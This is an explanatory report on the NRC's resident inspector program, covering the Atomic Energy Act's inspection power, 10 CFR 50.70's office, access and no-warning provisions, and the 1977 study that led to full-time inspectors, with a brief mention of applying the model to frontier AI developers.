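# Inspection Powers under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC's Office-Space Rule for Resident Inspectors, and an Equivalent Clause for AI Developers

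## What is a resident inspector, and what law stands behind one?

A resident inspector is an employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who works full time at one nuclear site, usually a power plant, and checks whether the company running it meets federal safety requirements. The inspector walks the buildings, reads the records and watches the staff at work, but answers to the NRC and has no part in running the reactor. Section 161(o) of the Atomic Energy Act authorizes the NRC to require records and provide for inspections, and a regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the plant to let inspectors in and give them office space. This arrangement is a possible model for government inspection of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

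In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and at reactors under construction. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* put the number of reactors in the fleet at 95, including Palisades in Michigan, which had yet to restart. Every operating plant has at least two residents. The NRC (2026) said in March that this would continue, even as it cut the hours of its baseline inspection, the minimum that every operating reactor receives. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the inspection manual chapter for operating plants, assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three, though the agency can grant exceptions.

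### The Acts of 1954 and 1974

Until 1954, no private company in the United States could own a power reactor. A 1946 law had put atomic energy under the control of a government body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress replaced that law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which, according to the NRC's *Our History*, made commercial nuclear power possible for the first time. Under the new Act, a private company could build, own and run a reactor, but only if it had a federal license and met the AEC's requirements for protecting public health and safety. Companies that apply for a license know that they will be inspected.

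The 1954 Act also gave the AEC two conflicting jobs, encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the NRC, a growing number of critics during the 1960s charged that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11 of that year. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy, recount how the act split the AEC in two. Research and development went to a body that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Regulation went to the NRC, an independent five-member commission that opened on January 19, 1975.

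The 1974 Act left the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 in force but transferred its regulatory powers to a new agency, the NRC, which came into existence in 1975. The NRC therefore inspects reactors under a paragraph of the 1954 Act.

### The ladder of authority

Whether a plant must comply with an inspector's request depends on where the requirement comes from. The NRC states in the front matter of its compilation of nuclear statutes that requirements are binding only if they come from laws, regulations, licenses or orders.

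Only Congress can make or change a statute. Under the statute, the NRC makes regulations that apply to every licensee of the kind they name, and it normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments before it changes one. A license condition binds a single plant. The most important conditions are the plant's technical specifications, which set its operating limits, such as how long it may run with a piece of safety equipment out of service. An order is a command from the NRC to particular licensees, and the agency can use one to impose a new duty without first making a general rule.

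| Level | Who makes it | What it contributes to resident inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Section 161(o): the power to require records and provide for inspections |
| Regulation | The NRC, for a whole class of licensees | 10 CFR 50.70: open records and premises, the rent-free office, entry without delay ("immediate unfettered access"), and the ban on telling staff that an inspector has come (the no-warning rule) |
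| License condition | The NRC, for one plant | The operating limits against which residents check the plant |
| Order | The NRC, to particular licensees | No standing provision; a means of enforcing duties or adding to them |
| Below the ladder | The NRC, for its own staff | The number of residents, the limit on their time at one site, the baseline inspection program |

Most of what a resident does from day to day is set out in the documents in the bottom row. The inspection manual contains instructions for NRC staff and does not bind licensees. The NRC warns in the manual that an inspector who tries to force the program's requirements on a plant is misusing them and may be imposing a "backfit", a new requirement on an existing plant that the agency must justify separately. SECY papers, the memoranda in which NRC staff put decisions or information before the Commissioners, do not bind licensees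 either.

Some parts of this arrangement are easier to change than others. 10 CFR 50.70 requires a licensee to house inspectors but doesn't require the NRC to send them, so the agency could reduce the number of residents by changing its own policy. The NRC can also change the licensee's duties, though that takes longer. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor regulations, with 30 days for public comment after publication. None of the ten changes it lists concerns an inspector's office or right of entry, and the closest is a reduction in routine reporting and recordkeeping. The NRC could use the same procedure to amend 10 CFR 50.70, but not Section 161(o), which is part of the Atomic Energy Act.

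### Who is responsible for safety

The NRC holds the licensee responsible for safety, and the inspector checks that the licensee meets that responsibility. Ernst Volgenau, who then directed the NRC's inspection office, explained why in *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977), a SECY paper recommending full-time inspectors at the plants. He argued that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant" and that it comes from conservative design, capable people and good management. The agency therefore concentrated on the licensee's quality assurance, the systematic checks a company uses to make sure that a part or system will work, rather than trying to approve the parts one by one.

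One reason for this is that a few inspectors cannot look at everything in a nuclear plant. The NRC acknowledges that its program covers only small samples of what a licensee does. It calls them "smart" samples because it picks them for their importance to risk, not at random. Another reason is that if a valve became acceptable because an inspector signed for it, the company could use the signature to deflect blame when the valve failed.

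The weakness of this approach is that the inspector relies on the company's own controls, and a company with poor controls may also be poor at noticing their faults. The April 1977 staff study attached to Volgenau's paper partly credited the approach for the industry's excellent safety record, but the accident at Three Mile Island two years later weakened that claim. The NRC has kept the principle, and when it revised its oversight in March 2026, it repeated that plant operators remain responsible for safety and for correcting violations. An inspector who finds a minor fault, for example, reports it to the licensee, which logs and fixes it through its own corrective action program. The NRC does not track minor faults itself.

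### What a resident does

The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026) describes how residents routinely keep up with a plant. In the control room, the inspector checks the panels for equipment in unexpected positions, drifting readings and alarms that have stayed on. The inspector also checks that the plant is within its technical specifications and talks to the operators when they are free. Several times a week, the inspector reads the operators' logs and the lists of equipment out of service. Residents pay particular attention to leaks. In many plants, radioactive water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water in large heat exchangers called steam generators. Residents tell headquarters if more than three gallons a day leaks from one side to the other.

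Residents also sit in on the plant's own meetings, such as shift handovers, to learn what work is coming and where to spend their time. When they tour the plant, the NRC wants them to notice corrosion, loose anchor bolts, standing water, scaffolding that could get in the way of safety equipment, and people who look too tired for their jobs. An inspector may also join a plant operator on equipment rounds to find out about defects and workarounds that nobody has written down, which seems hard to do from a distance.

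According to the NRC, resident inspectors also watch tests and repairs of important equipment, ask employees whether they have safety concerns, and review corrective action records to see whether the company has found and fixed its problems. Employees can bring allegations directly to the resident.

Much of this work does not appear in public records, because inspectors need not write up their monitoring of the plant's status in an inspection report. If a single issue will take more than about half an hour, the inspector is supposed to switch to a formal inspection procedure. The NRC publishes its residents' assessments in quarterly reports, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*.

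Resident inspectors mostly work office hours. The NRC wants someone covering the site from Monday to Friday, and the site should not go more than three working days in a row without qualified cover. For nights, weekends and holidays, the NRC asks for at least 50 hours of inspection per site per year, at unpredictable times, and visiting inspectors' hours count toward the total. Nights and weekends add up to more than 5,500 hours a year, so the minimum covers less than 1% of them.

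When something goes wrong, the resident inspector is normally the NRC's first source of independent information. The agency's *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025) provides a checklist that covers reactor power, coolant pressure, electricity supply, how heat is leaving the reactor, and any release of radioactivity. An inspector on site can usually collect and verify these items in under 15 minutes. Managers and risk analysts use this information to decide whether to send a special team. If no inspector is at the plant, an officer at headquarters takes over until regional staff can respond.

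### What a resident cannot do

A resident cannot operate the plant. Operators need a personal license, which the NRC grants after an examination, and the inspector does not have one. The NRC also tells its inspectors to stay out of the operators' way. During an event, usually only one inspector should be in the control room, standing where he or she blocks nobody's view. Inspectors save their questions for a quiet moment, unless they believe an operator is about to endanger people or the plant.

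Resident inspectors may enter the control room unannounced, but the plant's own entry rules apply in the area immediately around the controls, where an inspector may have to ask the operators for permission. The NRC forbids inspectors to demand entry to this area under any circumstances. An inspector who is refused and still needs to get in takes the request to the plant's management and informs NRC management.

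A resident who finds a serious problem raises it with the plant and reports it to NRC managers, and the agency decides whether to take enforcement action. The resident's opinion is not an order, but the NRC cautions inspectors that licensees may treat even a casual remark as a requirement, which would blur the line between inspecting the plant and directing it. Residents are also not allowed to recommend a contractor to fix the problem, because federal ethics rules bar government employees from using their office to endorse a business.

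### Training, independence and the regional offices

Residents come from the Navy's nuclear program, from the industry or straight from college, and most have degrees in engineering or science. They train alongside experienced inspectors and at the NRC's technical center in Chattanooga, Tennessee. To qualify, according to the NRC, candidates go before a board of at least three members, who test how well they can apply their training to situations likely to come up at a plant. Residents take a refresher course every three years on the type of reactor at their site.

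A resident inspector who spends years with the same plant staff may come to see things their way. Residents usually live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. They must also disclose any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. The NRC limits how long they can stay at the plant; the maximum was seven years in 2022, and the agency's 2026 manual allows ten.

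Besides residents, the NRC has inspectors who work from four regional offices and travel to the plants. Inspectors normally worked from regional offices until the NRC launched the resident program in 1978. Volgenau describes one exception, a two-year trial begun in 1974 that stationed two inspectors close to the reactor sites they covered. The NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* describes an organization in which one division in each region manages the residents and another supplies specialists in fields such as fire protection, digital controls, radiation safety and emergency planning. A resident knows one plant well and sees it on most working days, while a regional inspector covers a specialty at many plants and can do part of the work, such as reviewing procedures, from the regional office. Visiting inspectors ask the senior resident about the state of the plant before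 an inspection, and report their findings to the senior resident before they meet the plant's management.

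## What exactly must a reactor licensee allow?

A licensee's duties toward inspectors come from one paragraph of the Atomic Energy Act and about a page of regulation.

### The power in Section 161

Section 161 is a long list of the Commission's powers. Paragraph (o) is headed "Reports" in the current text, which is in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, and it covers inspection in only part of a sentence. It authorizes the Commission to require reports, to require companies to keep records, and "to provide for such inspections" of certain activities as may be necessary.

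Those activities fall under five kinds of license. Three are for materials: special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), source material (thorium and unenriched uranium) and byproduct material (mainly radioactive substances that reactors produce). The other two are for facilities and together cover commercial reactors and reactors for research or medical therapy. Paragraph (o) also covers types of nuclear research that the Act lists elsewhere, whether or not the research is licensed.

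The only limit is that reports, records and inspections must be such "as may be necessary to effectuate the purposes of this chapter", meaning the purposes of the Act. This limit is loose because the Act has many purposes. Paragraph (o) expressly includes Section 105, on antitrust, so the power extends beyond safety. The Commission first decides what is necessary, and a company can dispute that decision in court.

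Paragraph (o) does not mention offices, resident inspectors, hours of the day or advance notice, and it does not require the NRC to inspect at any particular frequency. Congress was much more specific in another paragraph of Section 161, which lists nine utilities that the Commission may sell. The section's only property provisions let the Commission buy, lease and hold property for the government, and no paragraph entitles it to free space in a licensee's building.

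The office-space rule therefore depends on combining paragraph (o) with paragraph (p), which lets the Commission make, amend and rescind the regulations it needs to carry out the Act. Whether that combination allows the government to occupy private space without paying rent is both a statutory and a constitutional question. Paragraph (n) lets the Commission delegate most of its functions, including inspection, to its officers, so the five Commissioners need not approve each visit.

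Under paragraph (c), the Commission can instead conduct investigations, put witnesses under oath, and issue subpoenas that order people to testify or produce documents at a place it chooses. A subpoena can go to "any person", including a supplier or a former employee who has no license. But it produces documents and testimony, and the recipient has advance notice, so it would be of little use for checking a plant's current condition, such as whether a valve is leaking.

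### Records, premises, activities and materials

The regulation has five operative parts, and they do not all bind the same companies.

| Paragraph of 10 CFR 50.70 | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Applicants, and holders of licenses, construction permits or early site permits | Permit inspection of records, premises, activities and licensed materials |
| (b)(1) and (b)(2) | Licensees and construction permit holders, once the NRC asks | Provide an office and keep it heated, lit and clean |
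| (b)(3) | Licensees and construction permit holders | Admit residents, and other inspectors whom the NRC has named, without delay |
| (b)(4) | The same, but only for power reactors | Make sure that staff and contractors do not announce an inspector |

Paragraph (a) of the NRC's *§ 50.70* requires a company to permit inspection by "duly authorized representatives of the Commission" from the moment the company applies for a license, so an applicant must open its records even before it starts building. The paragraph dates from January 1956, nineteen years before the NRC opened. Later amendments have updated it, for instance by adding a reference to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974.

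"Activities" may be the most useful word in the paragraph, because it allows an inspector to watch a pump test as it happens without having to rely on the test report. All four things open to inspection must be "related to the license", so a utility need not show the inspector the books of its gas business. The paragraph then repeats the statute's limit, that inspection must be necessary for the purposes of the Act, and again counts antitrust among those purposes.

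A right to inspect records is of little use if the company keeps none. The neighboring regulation, 10 CFR 50.71, as printed with a 2014 copy of NRC's *§ 50.70 Inspections*, requires each licensee to maintain the records that its license, the regulations and the Commission's orders call for. Paragraph (a) of § 50.70 is broader, since it covers the company's records related to the license whether or not a rule required the company to create them. Inspectors can therefore see an engineer's memo raising a concern if one exists, but the engineer has no general duty to write one.

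### The office

A reactor licensee must provide rent-free office space for the exclusive use of NRC inspection staff if the director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation asks for it. The licensee also supplies heat, air conditioning, light, electrical outlets and cleaning. The NRC brings its own furniture, supplies and communication equipment.

The office must be convenient to the facility and have full access to it, which rules out a room in the nearest town. It must also give the inspector "both visual and acoustic privacy", which protects the inspector from being watched or overheard in the room. This wording does not mention electronic monitoring or corridor cameras that record who visits.

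For a site with one reactor, the space must be adequate for a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting NRC staff. It must also be "generally commensurate" with other offices at the site, so a licensee could not put the inspector in a storeroom while its own engineers had proper offices. The director has to approve the space. The suggested size is 250 square feet, a room about 16 feet on each side, but this is only a guide, and a trailer is acceptable.

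The size rule does not match current staffing. It provides for one full-time inspector at a single-reactor site, where the NRC now stations two, and lets the agency request more space for additional inspectors at sites with several reactors. The director's power to approve the space probably resolves this in practice, but a licensee could object by citing the words "a full-time inspector". The NRC's rule for uranium enrichment plants avoids this problem by requiring enough room for "the NRC resident inspection staff", whatever their number.

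### Entry, and why "at any time" is the wrong paraphrase

The reactor rule, 10 CFR 50.70, gets its force from paragraph (b)(3), which requires the licensee to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". People often summarize the rule as saying that inspectors may enter at any time, but it does not contain that phrase, and paragraph (a) sets no hours.

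The NRC's rules for other licensees do limit when it can inspect. Under *§ 40.62*, a company that holds source material must let the Commission inspect the material and premises "at all reasonable times". It must produce records "upon reasonable notice", and only those that NRC regulations require it to keep. Such a company can argue that 2 a.m. is not a reasonable time, or that an hour is not reasonable notice for producing files. A reactor licensee cannot make either argument, because § 50.70 contains neither phrase.

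"Immediate" governs how long the inspector waits after arriving. The right to arrive in the middle of the night comes mostly from the comparison with regular employees. At a power reactor, employees come through the gate at all hours to work their shifts, so the inspector may too. The comparison would support less access at a site where regular employees didn't work at night. At a half-built plant with locked gates and one watchman, for example, a company could argue that its regular employees had no access at that hour either, and the regulation does not resolve this case.

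The comparison with regular plant employees also limits the inspector's access. The inspector gets access only after "proper identification" and compliance with the plant's controls for security, radiation protection and personal safety. If employees must go through a metal detector and wear a dosimeter, a device that records radiation dose, so must the inspector. It is unclear which employees set the standard. A payroll clerk and a reactor operator are both regular plant employees, but they have access to different areas. An inspector limited to the clerk's areas would be of little use, and the word "unfettered" counts against such a narrow reading.

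Paragraph (b)(3) entitles resident inspectors assigned to the site to immediate entry, along with other inspectors whom the NRC's regional administrator has identified as likely to inspect it. Other NRC employees can still inspect under paragraph (a), if duly authorized, but are not entitled to immediate entry.

Other NRC rules grant this strong form of access in almost the same words. They include *§ 10.70.55 Inspections*, which covers facilities that handle special nuclear material, such as fuel factories, and the rules for enrichment plants and spent fuel storage. The spent fuel rule also repeats the guide of 250 square feet. All of these rules provide for resident inspectors and their offices. The source-material rule provides for neither, so the stronger right of entry appears where a permanent inspector is possible.

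### The no-warning rule

Even if an inspector is let in immediately, a guard can telephone ahead and give staff time to change what they are doing. Paragraph (b)(4), added after the office and entry provisions, addresses this. It requires a power-reactor licensee to ensure that its employees and contractors do not announce or "otherwise communicate" an inspector's arrival or presence to other people at the facility unless the inspector asks them to.

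The verb "ensure" puts the burden on the licensee. It cannot defend itself merely by saying that it told the guards to keep quiet, or that the person who sent the text message worked for a subcontractor. "Otherwise communicated" covers radio codes and hand signals as well as loudspeaker announcements.

However, the ban applies only to inspectors with authorized access under paragraph (b)(3), and only to messages to "other persons at the facility". A guard who called a vice president at a distant head office would not clearly break it, although the company would break it if the vice president then called the control room. The ban also does not stop workers, who may see the resident every day, from recognizing the resident and tidying up as the resident approaches.

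### Escorts, delay and damage

A dispute over the meaning of "immediate unfettered access" began within months of the 1979 rule that introduced the phrase. An NRC inspector questioned the entry procedures at Point Beach, a plant in Wisconsin, and its owner, Wisconsin Electric, explained its position in a letter that October. The NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities* (HPPOS-164) summarizes the letter and the agency lawyers' answer. The document is only a staff position, but it shows how the NRC interpreted the phrase.

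Wisconsin Electric planned to hold an entrance meeting with each inspector and then provide an escort. It would waive the escort only for an inspector who knew the plant well and whom the staff knew. If an inspector arrived unannounced outside working hours and wanted to go beyond the areas where the night crew normally worked, the company might have to call in an escort. It considered this "minor delay" justified by safety and security. If the inspector gave notice, an escort would be ready.

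Wisconsin Electric also complained that the NRC had changed the rule's wording without asking for public comment on the change. The proposed rule had included a sentence about establishing the purpose and scope of an inspection so that the plant could plan for it. The final rule dropped that sentence and added "unfettered". The company's procedural complaint had merit, but the deletion also makes its entrance meeting hard to defend, because the deleted sentence would have supported such a meeting.

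The NRC's lawyers based their answer on the word "equivalent". If a plant requires its own new employees to take a training course of reasonable length, or to have an escort while they learn their way around, it can require the same of an inspector. Once the inspector knows the site, identification at the gate should be enough for immediate entry without an escort. A plant may insist on escorting a nonresident inspector only into vital areas (which contain the most important safety equipment) and into radiation or contaminated areas. Any delay at the gate beyond what regular employees experience is a violation.

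This reading gives the licensee part of what it wanted. A visiting specialist who wants to see a contaminated pump room at night may have to wait for someone to come in, and the lawyers put no limit on that wait. Resident inspectors benefit more from the rule than visitors do, because they take the plant's training once and then use it every day.

Wisconsin Electric also wanted escorts because it believed that the NRC would not compensate the utility or the public if an inspector damaged something. The lawyers replied that another set of regulations, 10 CFR Part 14, lets anyone file a claim for damage that an NRC employee causes through negligence or a wrongful act while on duty. Filing a claim does not guarantee payment. A company whose reactor shut down because an inspector leaned on a switch would still have to show that the inspector was at fault.

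HPPOS-164 dates from May 1980, before the no-warning rule. A plant that called in an escort today would tell at least one more person that an inspector had arrived. It is probably safest to let the inspector ask for the escort, since paragraph (b)(4) permits communication at the inspector's request.

### A visit at 2 a.m.

Suppose a resident inspector arrives at a plant unannounced at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The inspector wants to see the control room, walk through a pump room inside a radiation area, and read the records of a contractor that recently overhauled the pump.

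Paragraph (b)(3) lets the guard at the gate check the resident inspector's badge and carry out the same search that employees undergo. The guard may not make the inspector wait for a manager, and the rule does not require the inspector to give a reason for the visit before entering. Paragraph (b)(4) forbids the guard to warn the control room that the inspector has arrived.

The access requirement is easy to apply to the control room. Operators are on duty there all night and regular employees can reach them, so the resident inspector can walk in too, subject to the plant's rules for the area around the controls.

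In the radiation area, the resident must meet the plant's usual conditions, such as wearing a dosimeter and protective clothing. If the dose rate has closed the pump room to everyone, including employees, the resident must stay out too. Otherwise, a resident who has completed the site's training needs no escort, and the company could not refuse entry just because the radiation protection manager would prefer to be there.

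The rule is harder to apply to the contractor's records. Paragraph (a) gives access to "his records", meaning those of the applicant or license holder. The resident can inspect the work order, the test results and any report the contractor handed over, because these are in the licensee's files. The paragraph does not appear to cover notes the contractor kept for itself, even in a cabinet on the site, because the contractor does not hold the license. The licensee might have a contractual right to those notes, and the NRC could then press it to use that right, but 50.70 does not require such a contract.

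The timing is uncertain too. Paragraph (a) sets no deadline for producing a document, and (b)(3) requires immediate "access" without specifying whether that covers documents as well as places. If a night-shift employee could open the file on a computer, the resident should be able to as well. But if the only copy is in an archive locked until Monday, the comparison with employees suggests that the resident has to wait.

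A utility's head office may also hold relevant records, such as engineering studies or the minutes of a meeting at which managers decided to postpone a repair. Paragraph (a) covers premises and records "related to the license" and is not limited to the reactor site, so the NRC has a good argument for inspecting these records. But paragraph (b)(3) concerns resident inspectors assigned to a site and compares their access with that of plant employees, and the no-warning rule protects inspectors only "at the facility". The NRC therefore has no clear right to immediate access at head office, even if it has a right to inspect there.

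The factory that made the pump is not covered by 50.70 unless it holds or is seeking its own license. The NRC can still use its subpoena power under Section 161(c), and it can inspect suppliers of important safety components under 10 CFR Part 21, which deals with reporting defects. For contractors, 50.70 holds the licensee responsible for what their workers say about an inspector's visit, but it gives the inspector no direct right to the contractors' own files.

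### What happens if the company refuses

A resident inspector has no power to force a locked door, so any penalty for refusing entry comes from the NRC or the courts. The authority line of 10 CFR 50.70 includes Sections 186, 187, 223 and 234 of the Act. The NRC can order the company to comply, and under Section 186 it can revoke a license for violating a regulation. Section 234 allows civil penalties. The base figure is $100,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have more than tripled, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Under Section 223, willfully violating a regulation issued under Section 161(o) is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction or an order enforcing a subpoena. None of these provisions is specific to inspection, and the sanctions vary widely in severity. A ten-minute delay at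 a gate would be a violation on the NRC's reading, but it is hard to imagine the agency closing a reactor over it. A company that kept inspectors out for a week would be risking its license.

### The text in 2026

The duties in 10 CFR 50.70 have long been stable. The 2014 print differs from the February 2026 text only in that the director of the Office of New Reactors also had a role in requesting and approving the inspectors' office space. The last amendment listed in the regulation's history is from November 2019.

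Much of the law around it is now changing. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations. In a September 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the resulting revision. The committee asked for a list of everything the agency had changed or expected to change, with the reason for each change.

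The NRC has also begun to put expiry dates on some regulations. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) explains that, under a different executive order, several existing rules will lapse on January 8, 2027. The February text of 50.70 came out after the sunset rule took effect and shows no expiry date. However, some future NRC regulations will have expiry dates, so a rewritten inspection rule might have one too.

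The broadest reactor proposal came in July 2026 and runs to more than 550 pages. The NRC (2026) called it the agency's most comprehensive modernization of reactor licensing in decades. Although its title includes "safety oversight", the announcement does not mention inspectors' offices or entry, and neither do the 17 key provisions listed in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A rule that long could include a small change that both summaries left out, but they would probably have mentioned a decision to abolish the resident's office.

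Two of the pending changes could still affect what an inspector finds. The July proposal would let plants choose a new set of quality assurance criteria that removes NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", and inspectors' access to suppliers is already weak. The overhaul that the agency proposed in September would cut routine recordkeeping, so inspectors would have fewer records to examine even though their right to see them would not change.

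Neither proposal was final by late October. That month the NRC completed a rule that lets applicants for commercial licenses use test data and analyses from reactor demonstrations under the Departments of Energy and War. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under Executive Order 14300. The rule amends Part 50, which includes 50.70, but it deals with the review of reactor designs.

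New reactors may come under different provisions. In March 2026 the Commissioners approved Part 53, a separate licensing route for advanced reactors. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that the route is optional, so a company can still apply under the older rules. NRC's *§ 53.1600* requires applicants and licensees to ensure that inspectors have "unfettered access" to sites and facilities, including those that the NRC has yet to license. The section does not use the word "immediate" or mention an office. These omissions are weak evidence of a change, because the section is only a general introduction and refers to § 53.1610 in connection with access.

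The NRC's proposed Part 57 is meant to allow microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks to be licensed quickly and deployed in large numbers. The proposal would also amend Part 50. The public comment period closed on June 15, 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists remote and autonomous operation among the topics on which the agency sought comment. The wording of 50.70 would be hard to apply to reactors run that way, because it measures an inspector's access by that of regular plant employees. If a company ran a reactor from a control center in another state and kept nobody at the site, there would be no regular plant employees to compare with, and the records and decision-makers would be elsewhere.

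## Why did the NRC put inspectors at the plants full time?

Before the resident program, NRC inspectors spent most of their working time away from the plants they inspected. In May 1977 Volgenau asked the Commissioners to place at least one inspector full time at every power reactor site, including those with a reactor still under construction. The request, SECY-77-138A, enclosed a staff study that compared five ways of organizing inspection and estimated what each would need by 1981. The Commissioners approved a resident program the next month.

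### A quarter of the time on site

Inspectors worked from five regional offices. One inspector or a small team typically visited an operating plant twice a month, for two or three days each time. According to Volgenau, inspectors spent about 25% of their time at the sites and most of the rest preparing for visits, evaluating their findings and writing them up. Inspectors had averaged 493 hours each on site the previous year.

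Even at the plant, inspectors spent most of their time reviewing procedures, management controls and records. The staff estimated that direct observation and independent measurement took up 20% to 30% of on-site time, so a typical inspector watched work or tested equipment for perhaps 100 to 150 hours a year.

The NRC therefore had to trust the companies' records. If a record showed that a technician had tested a pump on Tuesday, an inspector who arrived on Thursday could check that the record was complete and the procedure sound, but usually could not tell whether the test had gone as recorded. The NRC staff argued that an agency so dependent on records should do more to confirm them, though they did not accuse companies of falsifying any.

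The NRC staff considered the existing program technically adequate, so the case for change was partly about public confidence. Critics complained that the NRC made too few inspections, that its inspectors were seldom at the plants, and that they spent their visits on paperwork. The staff warned that even a sound program would always attract suspicion if it failed to convince the public. The staff also noted that the new Carter administration wanted better federal oversight of the industry.

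### The trial of 1974–76

The two-year trial of inspectors living near the plants began in June 1974, when the AEC was still the regulator. Each of the two inspectors covered two reactor sites. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014) dates the trial's end to October 1976.

The inspection office judged the trial a success. It concluded that the inspectors used their time more efficiently and that the NRC knew more about the state of the plants. Companies paid more attention to NRC requirements and accepted the inspectors more readily, which made it easier to see records. The office detected no loss of objectivity in either inspector.

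A trial with two inspectors and four sites could show that it was practical for an inspector to live near a plant, work away from the regional office and get along with the company. But it was too small to show that the arrangement made plants safer, since any improvement might have come from the people chosen or the plants they covered. The finding on objectivity is especially weak because a gradual change in one person's judgment is hard to detect, and each inspector split their time between two sites.

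The trial also did not test what Volgenau later recommended, an inspector who worked every day at a single site. Its evaluators preferred nearby inspectors to regional ones where three or more operating reactors lay within about 25 miles of each other, and they thought nearby inspectors would also suit plants in testing and startup.

The trial nevertheless influenced the whole comparison that followed. The staff acknowledged that hours on site do not directly measure how effective an inspection program is, but used them as an indicator because the trial had concluded that inspectors who were present more often inspected better.

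### The five alternatives

The staff projected each alternative to fiscal year 1981, when they expected to have 117 reactor sites to inspect. The staff numbers and costs below cover the whole inspection office, including its managers and fuel factory inspectors.

| Alternative | Arrangement | Staff | Cost ($ million) | On-site hours (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current program | Inspectors travel from regional offices | 925 | 43.1 | 175 |
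| 2. Site vicinity | Some inspectors live near clusters of sites | 1,098 | 51.3 | 220 |
| 3. Full time on site | At least one inspector works at every reactor site | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375 |
| 4. Continuous on site | As 3, but with an inspector present 24 hours a day where a reactor is starting up or operating | 1,410 | 66.9 | 825 |
| 5. Continuous in control room | As 3, plus an inspector in each operating reactor's control room at all hours | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,320 |

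Alternatives 2 to 5 all kept regional inspectors for at least some of the work and added 157 people for special inspection teams. Some teams would appraise a company's overall performance, usually once a year at each site. Others would bring in contractors to repeat a sample of the company's tests and measurements.

Volgenau rejected alternative 2 because it cost only 7% less than alternative 3 but provided about 60% as many hours on site. It would also have put 13 inspectors near just 21 of the 117 sites, selected because they were close together, whether or not they had problems.

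Alternative 3 required 133 resident inspectors. Alternative 4 required five inspectors and a supervisor at each of 71 sites. Alternative 5 added 540 control-room inspectors for 108 reactors, assuming each could stand an eight-hour watch. The staff thought four hours was more reasonable, which would have required nine inspectors per control room instead of five, so alternative 5 would probably have cost well above the figure in the table.

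### What an extra hour cost

Moving from alternative 1 to alternative 3 would have cost $12.3 million more a year and added about 201,000 hours on site, or about $61 per added hour. Moving from alternative 3 to alternative 4, continuous coverage, would have cost another $11.5 million and added about 447,000 hours, or about $26 each. The staff chose alternative 3, even though the additional hours under alternative 4 looked cheaper.

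Part of the difference arises because the $61 includes the special teams, which needed many people but spent only about 41,000 hours a year on site. Alternatives 2 and 3 both included these teams, so the difference between them leaves out the teams' cost. Alternative 3 added $4.1 million and about 156,000 hours, or $26 per hour. An extra hour of presence therefore cost about the same whether it came from stationing residents at every site or from extending their coverage through the night, so the choice depended on what an inspector could usefully do in that hour.

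The staff also counted all the time a resident would spend at the plant, not only the time spent on inspection, because they reasoned that any contact with an inspector would encourage a company to take the NRC's requirements seriously. They assumed that a resident would spend 1,560 hours a year there, after leave and training. Of the roughly 207,000 hours that residents would spend on site under alternative 3, the staff assigned only about 63,000 to the existing inspection program. The rest would go to additional observation, independent inquiries and office work.

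The increase from 175,000 to 375,000 on-site hours looks larger than it was, because some of it came from a change in where inspectors wrote their reports. Writing a report counted as on-site time when a resident did it at the plant, but not when a regional inspector did it in Philadelphia or Atlanta.

### Why the staff stopped short of 24 hours

Volgenau called the choice between alternatives 3 and 4 the most difficult. Alternative 4 would have more than doubled the hours on site again, but it needed 263 more people. He argued that a full-time resident could already cover all the key events at a plant and that little of significance happened outside the main shift. Under alternative 3, residents would still make occasional unannounced visits at night.

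The staff also doubted that the NRC could hire the 488 site inspectors Alternative 4 called for without lowering its standards. Good inspectors might leave if they had to spend their nights watching a plant where nothing was happening. Under Alternative 5, reactor operators might also start deferring to the inspector beside them on decisions that were the company's to make.

In his summary of the alternatives, Volgenau claimed that alternative 3 would increase direct observation and measurement eightfold, that alternative 4 would increase them only modestly more, and that alternative 5 would do no better than alternative 3. This comparison was central to the recommendation because it implied that the extra hours under alternatives 4 and 5 would add little direct observation or measurement.

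The staff did not show how they arrived at the factor of eight, and it is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If inspectors spent 20% to 30% of 175,000 hours on observation and measurement, that was already 35,000 to 52,500 hours. Eight times as much would be 280,000 to 420,000 hours, which ranges from about three quarters to more than all of the roughly 376,000 hours that alternative 3 provided on site for every purpose. The staff may have started from a narrower definition of observation. The factor of eight deserves little weight, though a large increase is plausible because residents would have had about 144,000 hours beyond the existing program.

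The argument about night shifts is stronger, at least for planned work, because an inspector will see more maintenance and testing during the day if the company schedules most of it then. But accidents can happen at any hour, and the one at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began at about four in the morning.

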